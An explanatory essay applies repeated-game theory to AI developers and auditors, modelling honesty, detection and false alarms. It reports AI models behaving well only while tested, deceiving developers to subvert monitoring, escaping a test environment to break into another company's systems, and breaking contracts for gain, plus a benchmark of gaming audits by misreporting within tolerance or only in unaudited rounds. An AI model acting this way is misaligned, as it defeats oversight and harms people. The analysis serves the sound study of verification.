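# Trigger strategies and reputation in repeated games between AI developers and their verifiers

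## The developer, the verifier and the game they repeat

In game theory, a player using a trigger strategy cooperates for as long as the other side appears to, and stops after catching it cheating. Under the harshest version, grim trigger, the player never cooperates again. Economists use such strategies to explain why a firm keeps promises that nobody can force it to keep, usually because it would lose future business by breaking them. The same reasoning applies to companies that build artificial intelligence. They repeatedly make claims about how they trained a model, which tests it passed and which safeguards are running, and the people who rely on those claims can rarely confirm them in full. If one detected lie would end all future acceptance of a company's claims, honesty may be the most profitable course even for a company that could get away with most of its lies. This depends on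 how much the company gains from a lie, how often checks expose lies and how much it cares about later years.

Suppose a developer reports every quarter that it trained and tested a model as agreed. An auditor checks some of the reports and decides each time whether to accept the report. The auditor stands for any verifier, such as an evaluator, a regulator, a customer or an automated protocol. A defection is a knowingly false report or a hidden breach of the agreement.

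Real arrangements come fairly close to this. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers with yearly revenues above $500 million that build the largest models to send a state office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of those models, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule they set. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its work from within. One of them sends six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes the claims this team will assess. The first is "Training did not incentivize subversion", which means roughly that training gave the model no reason to work against its overseers.

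The assessors will see a lot, but far from everything. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists saved copies of models, source code, and training and evaluation data among the things OpenAI may show them. But in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of them can read the company's internal messages and only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. thezvi reports that Apollo's team may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, the team can say so. Limits like these make it more likely that a lie would go undetected, though nobody has a good estimate of how much more likely.

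### One round

Suppose first that there is only one report. If the auditor accepts an honest report, the developer earns v, the value of acceptance, because it can release the model and keep its customers. Payoffs are measured in units of one quarter's honest earnings, so v = 1. If the auditor accepts a false report, the developer earns v + g. The extra gain g, called the temptation, might come from skipping an expensive test or training past an agreed limit. In the example used from here on, g = 3, so the developer earns 4 from an accepted false report and 1 from an accepted honest one.

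The auditor gains w from accepting a true claim, because it or the public it acts for can then use a sound system. It loses L from accepting a false one. If the auditor refuses a claim, both sides get 0. The auditor spends k on staff time and computing each time it checks a claim, whatever the result.

| | Auditor accepts | Auditor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer reports honestly** | developer 1, auditor w | developer 0, auditor 0 |
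| **Developer defects** | developer 4, auditor −L | developer 0, auditor 0 |

Checking reduces the auditor's payoff by k in any cell and gives it a probability q of detecting a defection in the period in which it occurs. Here q = 0.25, the rate for an auditor that examines half the reports and spots half the lies in those it examines. The finding arrives after acceptance, so refusal starts in the next period, which is a reasonable assumption when an assessment takes months.

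In a single round there is no next period, so a finding has no consequences for the developer and lying earns the full 4. Even if the auditor could refuse on the spot whenever it caught a lie, lying would still earn 4 three times out of four, for an average of 3, compared with 1 for honesty. On-the-spot checking makes honesty the better choice only when q exceeds g/(v + g), which is 0.75 here, so anything below that counts as weak checking in a single round.

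If the auditor believes a report is honest with probability p, accepting it yields pw − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p is above L/(w + L). An auditor that loses four times as much from a false claim as it gains from a true one must therefore be more than 80 percent sure that the report is honest. It knows that a developer with nothing further at stake does best by lying, so it refuses, which also saves it k.

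Lying and refusing form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. The auditor would lose L by accepting a lie, and a developer facing refusal gets 0 whatever it reports. The auditor never accepts in any equilibrium of the single round, because if it accepted even occasionally, the developer would strictly prefer to lie, and the auditor would then do better to refuse. Both therefore get 0, although an accepted honest report would have given them 1 and w.

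Mailath and Samuelson (2013) open their survey, *Reputations in Repeated Games*, with an economic version of this trap, in which a firm chooses high or low effort and a customer chooses a customised or a standard product. High effort with the customised product would give the firm 2 and the customer 3, but the only equilibrium of a single round is low effort with the standard product, which gives each of them 1. This game differs slightly from the auditing game because low effort saves the firm money even when the customer distrusts it, whereas a liar gains nothing when nobody believes the lie.

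A large enough fine in the current round can deter violations without the threat of punishment in later rounds. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an AI operator that must remove certain data from a trained model, and an auditor that chooses how intensively to inspect. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice, as in an unannounced audit. The operator weighs the usefulness of its model against the expected fine and the quality it would lose if it had to redo the removal properly.

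Actual fines may be far too small to deter defection. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, changes to Senate Bill 53 included cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2 percent of one year's revenue. Requiring the developer to post money in advance as collateral, which it would forfeit if found to have defected, could increase the immediate penalty. Otherwise, deterrence has to come from the threat of losing future business.

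### The same round every quarter

In a repeated game, players play the same round many times and remember what they have seen. Each quarter the developer files a report and the auditor makes its decision, and neither knows of a final date. The auditor can therefore base its spring decision on what it found in winter, which it could not do in a single round.

How much that matters to the developer depends on the discount factor δ, the weight from 0 to 1 that it puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. δ reflects both ordinary impatience and the chance that the relationship will end. A developer that values next quarter's money at 99 percent of today's, and sees a 96 percent chance that it will still be dealing with this auditor by then, has a δ of about 0.95, the value used in the example. Over a full year, that compounds to about 0.81.

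The continuation value V is the discounted sum of what a developer in good standing expects to earn from now on. For one that stays honest and keeps being accepted, the sum is

V = v + δv + δ²v + δ³v + …

Everything after the first term is δ times the whole series, so V = v + δV, and therefore

V = v/(1 − δ) = 1/0.05 = 20.

At δ = 0.95, good standing is worth V = 20 quarters of honest profit, even though the profits have no fixed end. The first five years account for about 12.8 of the 20. If permanent refusal starts next quarter, the developer keeps whatever it earns this quarter and loses future profits worth δV = 19. V is sensitive to the developer's patience and would be only 10 at δ = 0.90.

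| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | developer's payoff per period from honest, accepted claims | 1 |
| g | temptation: extra one-period gain from a defection | 3 |
| q | chance of detecting a defection in the period in which it occurs | 0.25 |
| δ | discount factor | 0.95 |
| V | continuation value of good standing | 20 |
| e | false-alarm rate: chance per period of wrongly finding that an honest developer defected | 0 to begin with |
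| S | collateral | 0 to begin with |
| w, L, k | verifier's gain from a true claim, loss from a false one, cost of checking | positive, left open |

Repetition makes honesty possible but does not guarantee it. Mailath and Samuelson note that in the firm-and-customer game, a sufficiently patient firm can end up with any average payoff from 1 to 2, where 1 is the result of repeating the bad single round forever. The auditing game has the same bad equilibrium. If the developer would lie when believed, the auditor makes no mistake by refusing every report from the first day. When the players already know each other's payoffs, twenty honest reports give the auditor no new reason to expect a twenty-first. In this version of the game, only the shared expectation of what would follow a lie sustains honesty.

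That expectation has to be believable. Suppose the auditor announces that it will accept nothing more after one detected lie. If the developer then stays honest and the checks never err, the auditor never has to act on the threat. Nash equilibrium asks only whether either side would gain by changing its plan while the other's plan stays fixed, so an empty threat can pass. Subgame perfection is stricter. The plans must be best replies to each other from every point the game could reach, including points that nobody expects to reach, such as the quarter after a detected lie. (Because the auditor misses some lies, theorists apply the test here to each possible record of public findings.)

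The auditor's best choice in that quarter depends on what both sides expect the developer to do next. If they expect it to go back to honest reporting, the auditor forgoes w each time it refuses. It would therefore rather relent, and a developer that foresees this has little to fear. If both sides expect the developer to lie whenever anyone believes it, refusal is the auditor's best choice in every later quarter, and the developer loses nothing by lying as expected. This is the one-round equilibrium repeated every quarter, and it gives the auditor a reason to carry out the threat. Such expectations are mathematically possible, but it is much less clear whether people would go on expecting lies from a company that has since replaced its managers.

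### What the threat can deter

Suppose a quarterly report falsely states that the model passed the agreed tests. The developer may know that the model failed. Or the model may have recognised the tests and behaved well only while they lasted, fooling the developer too. Or an engineer may have run an outdated version of the tests without noticing. The auditor sees the same false statement in all three cases, but the developer defected only in the first. The second is misconduct by the model, and the third is an honest mistake.

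The distinction matters because a threat works by changing a choice. A developer that knows the truth can weigh g against the loss of V, but the prospect of refusal cannot make a developer retract a statement it believes. The threat can still act indirectly, since a developer that fears refusal may test more carefully or run its models under tighter control, but the model itself has no future business at stake. If the auditor treats a deceived or careless developer as a liar, that counts as a false alarm, the quantity e in the table.

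California's Senate Bill 53 makes similar distinctions. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Separately, it treats a model's deception of its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring as a "critical safety incident" if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer must report such an incident within 15 days of discovering it. A developer therefore does not defect merely by being deceived by its model, but it does if it discovers the deception and then files a clean report.

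Actual cases are messier. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the episode as evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". California's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that the company knew the models were dangerous but still tested them in an insecure setting with too little supervision. Both descriptions could be true. The break-in was misconduct by the models, but the company decided where and how to test them, and a threat to the company can influence that kind of decision.

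The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That is much closer to an accusation of defection, and would fully be one if OpenAI made a promise it knew to be false. A company spokesperson replied that the suit singles OpenAI out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports the company has published since.

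A developer might also skip a test to avoid having to report a bad result. It could then truthfully say that it knows of no failure. But if it had agreed to run the test and hides that it did not, it has defected. Because it does this knowingly, the threat of refusal can deter it as directly as it can deter a lie.

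## How the threat of permanent refusal makes honesty pay

Suppose a developer with a clean record is about to file this quarter's report. The auditor follows grim trigger, and its checks never produce false positives.

If the developer reports honestly, its total is v + δV = 1 + 19 = 20, as before.

Suppose instead that it lies this quarter and plans to be honest afterwards. It earns v + g now. With probability 1 − q the auditor misses the lie, and the developer still has δV ahead of it. With probability q the auditor finds the lie, and the developer earns nothing from then on. Its total is

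v + g + (1 − q)δV = 4 + 0.75 × 19 = 18.25.

Compared with honesty, the lie brings in g for certain and loses δV with probability q. Honesty is therefore at least as good when

g ≤ qδV = qδv/(1 − δ).

In the example, the temptation is 3 and the threat is worth 0.25 × 19 = 4.75, so a lie leaves the developer 1.75 worse off on average.

To find how patient the developer must be, multiply both sides by 1 − δ, which gives g − gδ ≤ qvδ. Moving gδ to the right gives g ≤ δ(g + qv), and so

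δ ≥ g/(g + qv).

If the auditor detects every lie, the threshold for δ is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If it detects one lie in four, the threshold rises to 3/(3 + 0.25) = 0.923. A developer with δ = 0.95 still meets it, but one with δ = 0.90 does not. The second developer's future business is worth 9, so a one-in-four chance of losing it is an expected loss of 2.25, which is less than the 3 it gains by lying.

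The size of the future business can be easier to think about than δ. Dividing the condition by q gives δV ≥ g/q, so the developer's future business must be worth at least g/q. That is 3 quarters of honest earnings when detection is certain and 12 quarters when the auditor catches one lie in four.

| Detection probability q | Patience needed | Future business needed, g/q | Value of the threat at δ = 0.95 |
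|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 3 | 19 |
| 0.50 | 0.857 | 6 | 9.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.923 | 12 | 4.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.968 | 30 | 1.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.984 | 60 | 0.95 |

At δ = 0.95, the threat of permanent refusal just offsets the gain from lying when q, the probability of catching a lie, is 3/19, or about 0.158. The auditor therefore needs to catch only about one lie in six, compared with three in four in a single round where it could refuse on the spot.

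These figures cover only lies the auditor finds in the same quarter. If a leak or a lawsuit can expose a lie two years later, and the auditor would still refuse permanently, the developer risks more than the table shows.

### Lying every quarter

A developer that gets away with one lie may well try another. Let W be the value of lying in every quarter until the auditor finds out. The liar earns v + g now and, with probability 1 − q, is in the same position next quarter:

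W = v + g + (1 − q)δW, so W = (v + g)/(1 − (1 − q)δ) = 4/0.2875 ≈ 13.9.

The auditor takes four quarters on average to catch such a developer, which has usually collected several payments of 4 by then. Its expected discounted total is 13.9, still well below the 20 it would get by being honest.

The same threshold applies to constant lying. Honesty does at least as well as constant lying when v/(1 − δ) ≥ (v + g)/(1 − δ + qδ). Cross-multiplying gives v(1 − δ) + qδv ≥ v(1 − δ) + g(1 − δ), and cancelling v(1 − δ) leaves qδv ≥ g(1 − δ).

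An undetected lie leaves the developer's record clean, so next quarter it faces the same choice again. If one lie lowers its total from 20 to 18.25, planning a second lowers it further, to 17.0, and constant lying lowers it to 13.9. At δ = 0.90, lying raises the total instead, from 10 for honesty to 10.75 for one lie and 12.3 for constant lying. This reasoning depends on g, q and δ staying the same from quarter to quarter.

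Game theorists use a general version of this argument, called the one-shot deviation principle. When players discount the future, a plan is optimal if a player can't gain at any point in the game by changing a single period's choice. Game theorists therefore don't have to check every complicated scheme of alternating lies and honest reports.

### Why nothing harsher is available

Both sides also have reason to follow the plan after a detected lie, because from then on they repeat the one-round equilibrium. In that equilibrium, a developer that expects refusal has no reason to be honest, and an auditor that expects lies has no reason to accept. Together with the patience condition, this makes the plan subgame perfect, at least in theory.

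An auditor that can only accept or refuse has no worse threat than permanent refusal. Permanent refusal leaves the developer with 0 in every period, and the developer can always secure 0 by filing nothing. Theorists call this floor the minmax payoff, the most a player can guarantee itself when everyone else tries to keep its payoff as low as possible. To push the developer below 0, someone must already hold something that belongs to the developer, such as collateral.

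Other settings allow harsher threats. In a cartel, for example, firms agree to restrict output. If one cheats and they all go back to ordinary competition forever, each may still make a modest profit, so the threat is fairly mild. In the 1980s the economist Dilip Abreu showed that such firms can credibly threaten something worse. After a breach they flood the market for a while, so that all do badly, and then they return to the cartel. Each firm goes along with this because refusing would restart the bad spell and delay the return.

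Abreu called a set of the harshest credible punishments, one for each player, an optimal penal code. He proved that these punishments can sustain any outcome that other credible punishments can. To learn what a group can achieve, we therefore only need to find the worst equilibrium for each member.

In the auditing game, permanent refusal is the harshest punishment available, because it holds the developer to the lowest payoff the auditor can impose. Grim trigger is therefore an optimal penal code here, and below its threshold of 0.923 no pattern of acceptance and refusal could keep the developer honest in every quarter. A temporary refusal would punish a liar less, and while the checks make no mistakes, an honest developer gains nothing from a milder threat, because the auditor never carries it out.

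### What the folk theorem proves

The calculation above applies to one game. The general result is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew a version of it in the 1950s, before anyone published it.

James Friedman published a strong form of the folk theorem in 1971. It applies to any average payoffs that the players could reach together and that give each of them more than a Nash equilibrium of the single round does. If the players are patient enough, some subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game delivers those payoffs. The players sustain it by threatening to return permanently to the one-round equilibrium. The auditing game meets these conditions as long as checking costs the auditor less than the auditor gains from true reports.

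In 1986, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin replaced Friedman's benchmark, the payoff from a one-round equilibrium, with the minmax floor, which is often lower. They showed that patient players can sustain any reachable payoffs that give each player more than their floor. The punishments in their proof last a limited time. With three or more players, punishers receive a reward afterwards, so the players' interests must differ enough that one can be rewarded without rewarding all. Their theorem adds little for the auditing game, because the developer's floor and one-round equilibrium payoff are both 0.

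These theorems apply when players can see what the others did in earlier rounds. They do not cover an auditor that misses three lies in four, so the explicit calculation with q is still necessary. They also show only that some δ below 1 is high enough, not whether a company's actual δ is that high.

The larger gap concerns which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose, generously, that the auditor sees every lie and loses four times as much from a false report as it gains from a true one. Suppose also that both sides understand that the developer will lie in one of every ten quarters and the auditor will accept the report anyway. The developer averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 per quarter, more than the 1 it would earn by always being honest. The auditor averages 0.9w − 0.4w = 0.5w before the cost of checking, which is worse than with an honest developer but better than nothing. If both are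 patient enough, the folk theorem supports both this arrangement and honesty, and gives no reason to expect one over the other.

The economist Jean Tirole called this multiplicity of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) quote him in their review of experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, and criticise the common assumption that players will cooperate whenever an equilibrium allows it.

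### Contracts between AI agents

A recent theorem applies grim trigger to AI agents that negotiate and carry out contracts in ordinary language. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, suppose that two agents perform the same contract over and over. After each episode both learn for certain whether either of them broke it. Let R be what an agent earns when both comply, T what it earns by breaking the contract while the other complies, and P what it earns when both break it. With T > R > P, and if breaking the contract is the best reply to a partner that breaks it, both agents can sustain compliance when their common discount factor is at least

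δ* = (T − R)/(T − P),

taking the higher value if the two agents' thresholds differ.

For the developer in the example, T = 4, R = 1 and P = 0, so δ* = 3/4, which is the 0.75 threshold for certain detection. The proof depends on certain detection because it assumes every violation is punished immediately. A developer with δ = 0.90 would comply under the theorem's assumptions, but would lie to an auditor that catches one lie in four. The theorem therefore suits contracts whose breach is obvious, such as a missed payment, much better than claims about how a company trained its model.

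Sajja and Zimmermann also describe a way to get compliance without repeated interaction. Some agents may be able to stick to a plan even when breaking it would later benefit them. If the other side knows the plan before signing, such an agent does best by planning to comply, because nobody would sign with an agent that planned to cheat. However, an auditor that already knew the developer's plans would have little need to threaten refusal.

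In the experiments, three language models carried out 11-week catering contracts with programs that complied until they saw a breach, then stopped cooperating for the rest of the contract. When told only to maximise their own payoff, the models broke the contract first in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the 90 percent rate when it played the customer. It typically withheld the final payment after receiving all the goods, when the supplier had no more deliveries to refuse.

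Defection fell sharply, to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, when the researchers added a prompt that forbade it or described incentives such as repeated dealings. The agents also earned less. The drop in defection is encouraging for the theory, though a model may respond to a sentence about future dealings without taking their value into account.

### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have tested the patience condition mostly with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Experimenters imitate a game with no known end by having a computer continue each game for another round with probability δ. Subjects play many such games, usually with changing partners, and after each round they see what their partner did.

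Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects, 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, and 157,170 choices. They rescaled the payoffs so that mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives 0. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 1 + g, and the cooperator loses ℓ. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium when δ is at least g/(1 + g), which is the auditing threshold with v = 1 and q = 1. They derive this condition, as above, by assuming the other player follows grim trigger, which is also the strongest punishment available in this game.

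Patience clearly affects cooperation, but its full effect appears only after people have had practice. In a game with a mild temptation (g = ℓ = 0.5) and an equilibrium threshold of 0.33, the pooled data imply the following first-round cooperation rates.

| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game a subject plays | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

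Beginners hardly respond to δ, but by the fifteenth game, raising it from 0.105 to 0.895 increases cooperation by 61 percentage points. Game length alone does not explain such effects. Dal Bó used games with a fixed last round as controls in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*. The review reports that his subjects cooperated significantly more when the end was random, even though the expected length was the same.

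When δ was below the threshold, so that cooperation could not be an equilibrium, only 17 percent of subjects cooperated in the first round of the fifteenth game. Above the threshold, still only 53 percent did, and rates varied widely between versions of the game. One version, with δ = 0.95 and g = 2.57, is close to the developer's position in the example, although detection was certain. Its δ was well above the threshold of 0.72, yet by the seventh game only 60 percent of its 36 subjects cooperated in the first round.

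Part of the explanation is ℓ, which does not appear in the equilibrium condition. A player who is unsure of the other's intentions risks losing ℓ by cooperating alone. To account for this risk, Dal Bó and Fréchette ask whether grim trigger is still the better choice when the other player is equally likely to follow grim trigger or to always defect. This raises the threshold for δ to (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ). By the fifteenth game, 63 percent of subjects cooperated where δ passed this stricter test and 20 percent where it did not. Cooperation rates were very high only where δ was far above this threshold. In the auditing game, the corresponding risk falls on the auditor, which loses L if it trusts a liar, while an honest developer that is refused gets 0.

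The share of people who used grim trigger ranged from 0 to 43 percent across 17 versions of the game in which researchers either asked subjects for their strategies or inferred them from their choices. In the version with δ = 0.95, 6 percent used grim trigger, 25 percent played tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move and so forgives as soon as the other cooperates again, and 22 percent always defected. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) likewise found that these three accounted for most of the strategies their subjects chose.

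A temporary refusal deters lying much less than a permanent one. If the auditor refused for only one quarter after finding a lie, roughly as in tit-for-tat, the developer would risk 0.25 × 0.95, or about 0.24, to gain 3. People evidently do punish, but many forgive far too quickly to deter a developer with that much to gain.

All these subjects had to guess what their partner would do. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) instead had people play against a computer and told them it followed grim trigger. A developer whose auditor has made a completely believable threat is in a similar position. With the payoffs they used, it was optimal to cooperate in every round when δ was above 0.5 and to defect in every round when δ was below 0.5.

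Across two groups of students and one of online workers, only 1 to 3 percent of subjects made the optimal choice every time. About half of the subjects in the two main samples cooperated at least once after they had defected, which could only lose them points because the computer kept defecting once a subject had defected. Others began by cooperating and then defected in a round they apparently guessed would be the last. This became more common with experience, although the chance of another round never changed.

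Still, subjects cooperated more when δ was higher. In the main student group, first-round cooperation rose from 10 percent at δ = 0.1 to 76 percent at δ = 0.7. At that higher value, a subject who always cooperated could expect 250 points, against 190 for one who defected from the start. The roughly one quarter of students who defected in the first round therefore gave up at least 24 percent of what they could have expected to earn. In the auditing example, a developer who lies once gives up less than 9 percent.

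## Permanent refusal when detection makes mistakes

The patience threshold of 0.923 assumes that the auditor never accuses an honest developer (a false-alarm rate e of 0). But an honest developer can fail a real check because a test gives a different result on a second run, a server failure leaves a gap in a log, or the developer repeats in good faith a false claim that its model fooled it into believing.

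Under grim trigger, a false alarm ends the relationship just as a correct finding does. An honest developer earns v this quarter and keeps its good standing with probability 1 − e, so

V = v + δ(1 − e)V, which gives V = v/(1 − δ(1 − e)).

With e = 0.02, V falls from 20 to 1/0.069, or about 14.5. The developer faces this 2 percent risk of error every quarter. On average, the auditor would wrongly expel an honest developer after 50 quarters, and it would expel about a third of honest developers within five years.

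The comparison between lying and honesty changes too. A developer that lies once gets v + g + (1 − q)δV, and one that stays honest gets v + (1 − e)δV. Honesty is at least as good when

g ≤ δ(q − e)V.

Here q is the chance of any finding against a developer that lied, including a finding based on bad evidence. False alarms weaken the threat of expulsion because they shrink V, so the developer has less to lose. Honesty also protects the developer less reliably, since a lie raises the chance of expulsion only from e to q.

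With e = 0.02, the threat is worth 0.95 × 0.23 × 14.5, or about 3.17, barely more than the temptation of 3. With e = 0.03, V is 12.7, the threat is worth 2.66, and the developer does better by lying. At that error rate, an honest developer would last 33 quarters on average before being permanently refused by mistake.

Putting the formula for V into the condition and collecting terms gives a more useful version:

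δ(qv − e(v + g)) ≥ g(1 − δ).

In the example v + g is 4, so one extra percentage point of false alarms weakens deterrence as much as losing four points of detection. An appeal process that clears a few innocent developers may therefore help deterrence more than a larger inspection budget would. Solving for e shows that permanent refusal works in the example only while e is below about 0.023. If the developer is more patient, permanent refusal can work at a higher e, but only up to a limit. As δ approaches 1 the right-hand side goes to 0, and the condition still requires q to be at least 4e. If the auditor catches one lie in four and wrongly accuses more than one honest developer in sixteen each quarter, the developer does better by lying, however patient it is.

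Many statistical tests accept a 5 percent chance of a false positive. The auditor in the example examines half the reports, so such a test gives e = 0.025, which is already too high.

### Suspending the developer instead

Permanent refusal seems a harsh response to evidence that may be wrong. Suppose the auditor instead refuses for T quarters after a finding and then restores the developer to good standing. A finding now costs the developer δ(1 − δ^T)V instead of δV, and the value of good standing becomes

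V = v/(1 − δ + δe(1 − δ^T)).

Honesty is at least as good when g ≤ δ(q − e)(1 − δ^T)V. Solving this for the length of the suspension gives

1 − δ^T ≥ g(1 − δ)/(δ(qv − e(v + g))).

Without false alarms, the right-hand side is 0.632 and a suspension of 20 quarters is long enough. With e = 0.02, it rises to 0.929 and the auditor has to refuse for 52 quarters, or 13 years.

| False-alarm rate e | V under permanent refusal | Value of the permanent threat (needs 3) | Average time to wrongful expulsion | Shortest suspension that deters |
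|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4.75 | never | 20 quarters |
| 0.01 | 16.8 | 3.83 | 100 quarters | 28 quarters |
| 0.02 | 14.5 | 3.17 | 50 quarters | 52 quarters |
| 0.023 | 13.9 | 3.00 | 43 quarters | 143 quarters |
| 0.03 | 12.7 | 2.66 | 33 quarters | none |

The last column climbs steeply because a shorter punishment is a weaker threat, and near the threshold the threat can be weakened only slightly. Shortening the punishment there also benefits the honest developer very little. At e = 0.02, replacing permanent refusal with a 52-quarter suspension raises V only from 14.5 to 14.8.

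Suspension is much better than permanent refusal for a developer far from the threshold. With e still at 0.02 but δ = 0.99, a 20-quarter suspension deters lying and makes good standing worth 73.5, compared with 33.6 under permanent refusal. The auditor also gains, because it gets honest reports again after five years.

These figures are based on the assumption that a suspended developer earns nothing for years and then carries on as before. Many companies would not survive five years of refusal, let alone thirteen, so for them a long suspension is effectively permanent, even if the auditor calls it temporary.

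### Punishing when nobody has cheated

Economists first worked on this problem in the theory of cartels. Clarke (1983) relays George Stigler's warning that apparent cheating on a cartel agreement may be only outlying data. Green and Porter (1984) modeled this difficulty in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. As Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) describe the setting, everyone sees the market price but each firm's output is private, so a drop in price may come from weak demand or from a member secretly selling more than its share.

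The firms deal with this by agreeing on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, then restrict output again. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so every price war results from unexpectedly low demand. The firms know this but still carry out the price war, because each would start to cheat if a low price had no consequences.

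Likewise, in the auditing game, if the threat works, the developer is honest and every finding is a false alarm. The auditor can work this out, but the plan still requires it to refuse. Refusing is the auditor's best choice if it expects further lies, but that expectation is hard to sustain about a developer it believes is honest, unless a finding also changes its view of that developer.

Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti worked out how to design such punishments well, first for cartels in 1986 and then for repeated games in general in 1990. Their method splits an equilibrium into what the players do today and the continuation value that follows each possible public signal. Those continuation values must also come from equilibria, which lets a theorist calculate every payoff the players can achieve in equilibrium. They also proved that after each signal the players need only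 continue with one of the best equilibria or switch to one of the worst. A suspension is in effect a mixture of the two, since refusing for 52 quarters is as bad for the developer as a 93 percent chance of permanent refusal.

A blog post, *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), quotes Pearce's explanation that punishing a wider range of signals more mildly usually loses efficiency, because the wider range is worse at distinguishing good behaviour from bad. The auditor should therefore punish only the signals that best distinguish the two, and punish them severely.

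Suppose the auditor's evidence comes in two grades. It finds strong evidence after 20 percent of lies and 0.2 percent of honest reports, and weak evidence after another 5 percent of lies and 1.8 percent of honest reports. Acting on both grades gives the same q = 0.25 and e = 0.02 as before, with a threat worth 3.17. If the auditor ignores the weak evidence, it catches fewer liars, but V rises to 19.3 and the threat to 3.62. By the rearranged condition, evidence adds to deterrence only if it is more than (v + g)/v times as likely after a lie as after an honest report. In this example that threshold is 4, and the weak evidence is only 2.8 times as likely after a lie.

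### Misreporting within the noise

A developer that knows how much error the auditor tolerates can keep its lies inside that margin. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates this over 12 rounds of reporting. In each round, a firm reports a fairness score between 0 and 1 for its AI system and the number of cases behind it. In the rounds the auditor checks, it learns the true score and flags the report if the two scores differ by more than 1.96 standard errors. For a score near 0.5, that allows a gap of 0.031 when the firm reports on 1,000 cases and 0.098 when it reports on 100.

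The firm follows one of five strategies:

- Drift adds 0.05 to every score.
- Cherry-pick draws five noisy estimates and reports the highest.
- Delay reports the score from two rounds earlier.
- Attrition cuts the sample from 1,000 to 100 when the true score is low, and adds 0.05.
- OffAuditDrift adds 0.05 only in rounds that the auditor will not check.

The table gives the average round of detection under three of the five audit policies, counting the first round as 0.

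| Strategy | Audit every third round | Same, but flag any sample below 500 | Audit every fourth round, then every round after a suspicious gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Cherry-pick | 2.7 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Delay | 6.4 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Attrition | never | 2.0 | never |
| OffAuditDrift | never | never | never |

Crude drift, in which a firm overstates by 0.05 without shrinking its sample, fails at the first audit. If the firm shrinks its sample, the same overstatement passes every ordinary audit, because the auditor allows a wider margin for smaller samples. More frequent audits do not help. A minimum sample size does, but it would also flag a firm whose product really has few users.

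Attrition also shifts harm to people whom the firm leaves out of its samples. Burnat and Davidson multiply each misstatement by the number of people it affects. With audits every third round, the total for people counted in the unaudited reports falls from 400 under Drift to 39 under Attrition, while the total for people left out of the samples rises from 0 to 534.

OffAuditDrift succeeds because the firm sees the audit schedule in advance. Burnat and Davidson expect that it would no longer be guaranteed to escape if the auditor drew the schedule in private, though they have not yet run that version. The example's q = 0.25 also assumes that the developer doesn't know which half of its reports the auditor will examine. If it knew, it could lie in the other half with q = 0, and no value of V would deter it.

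In a separate test, honest firms reported scores with ordinary sampling error. The auditor wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the reports it checked. When it audited every third round, for four audits in total, it flagged 16.5 percent of honest firms at least once, so permanent refusal after one flag would have expelled about one in six. A stricter standard of proof cut this to 4 percent but delayed the detection of cherry-picking from round 2.7 to round 4.2.

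Burnat and Davidson wrote the simulation's strategies by hand, so a firm looking for the best response might do better. They based the settings on published audits of content moderation in the European Union, which is a different business from training frontier models. They also left out reputation and any consequences of a finding, so the results are relevant to q and e but don't show how a firm would react to a threat.

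### Judging a record instead of a single result

In the 1980s the economist Roy Radner proposed review strategies as a way to handle noisy evidence. An employer adds up a worker's results over many periods and compares the total with what honest effort should produce. A worker who passes starts a new review from zero. One who falls clearly short is punished for a time before the next review starts. Over a long review, luck tends to average out but persistent shirking does not, so the review can be lenient towards bad luck and still hard to cheat. Radner showed that when both sides are patient enough, such reviews can bring them close to the best outcome they could reach together.

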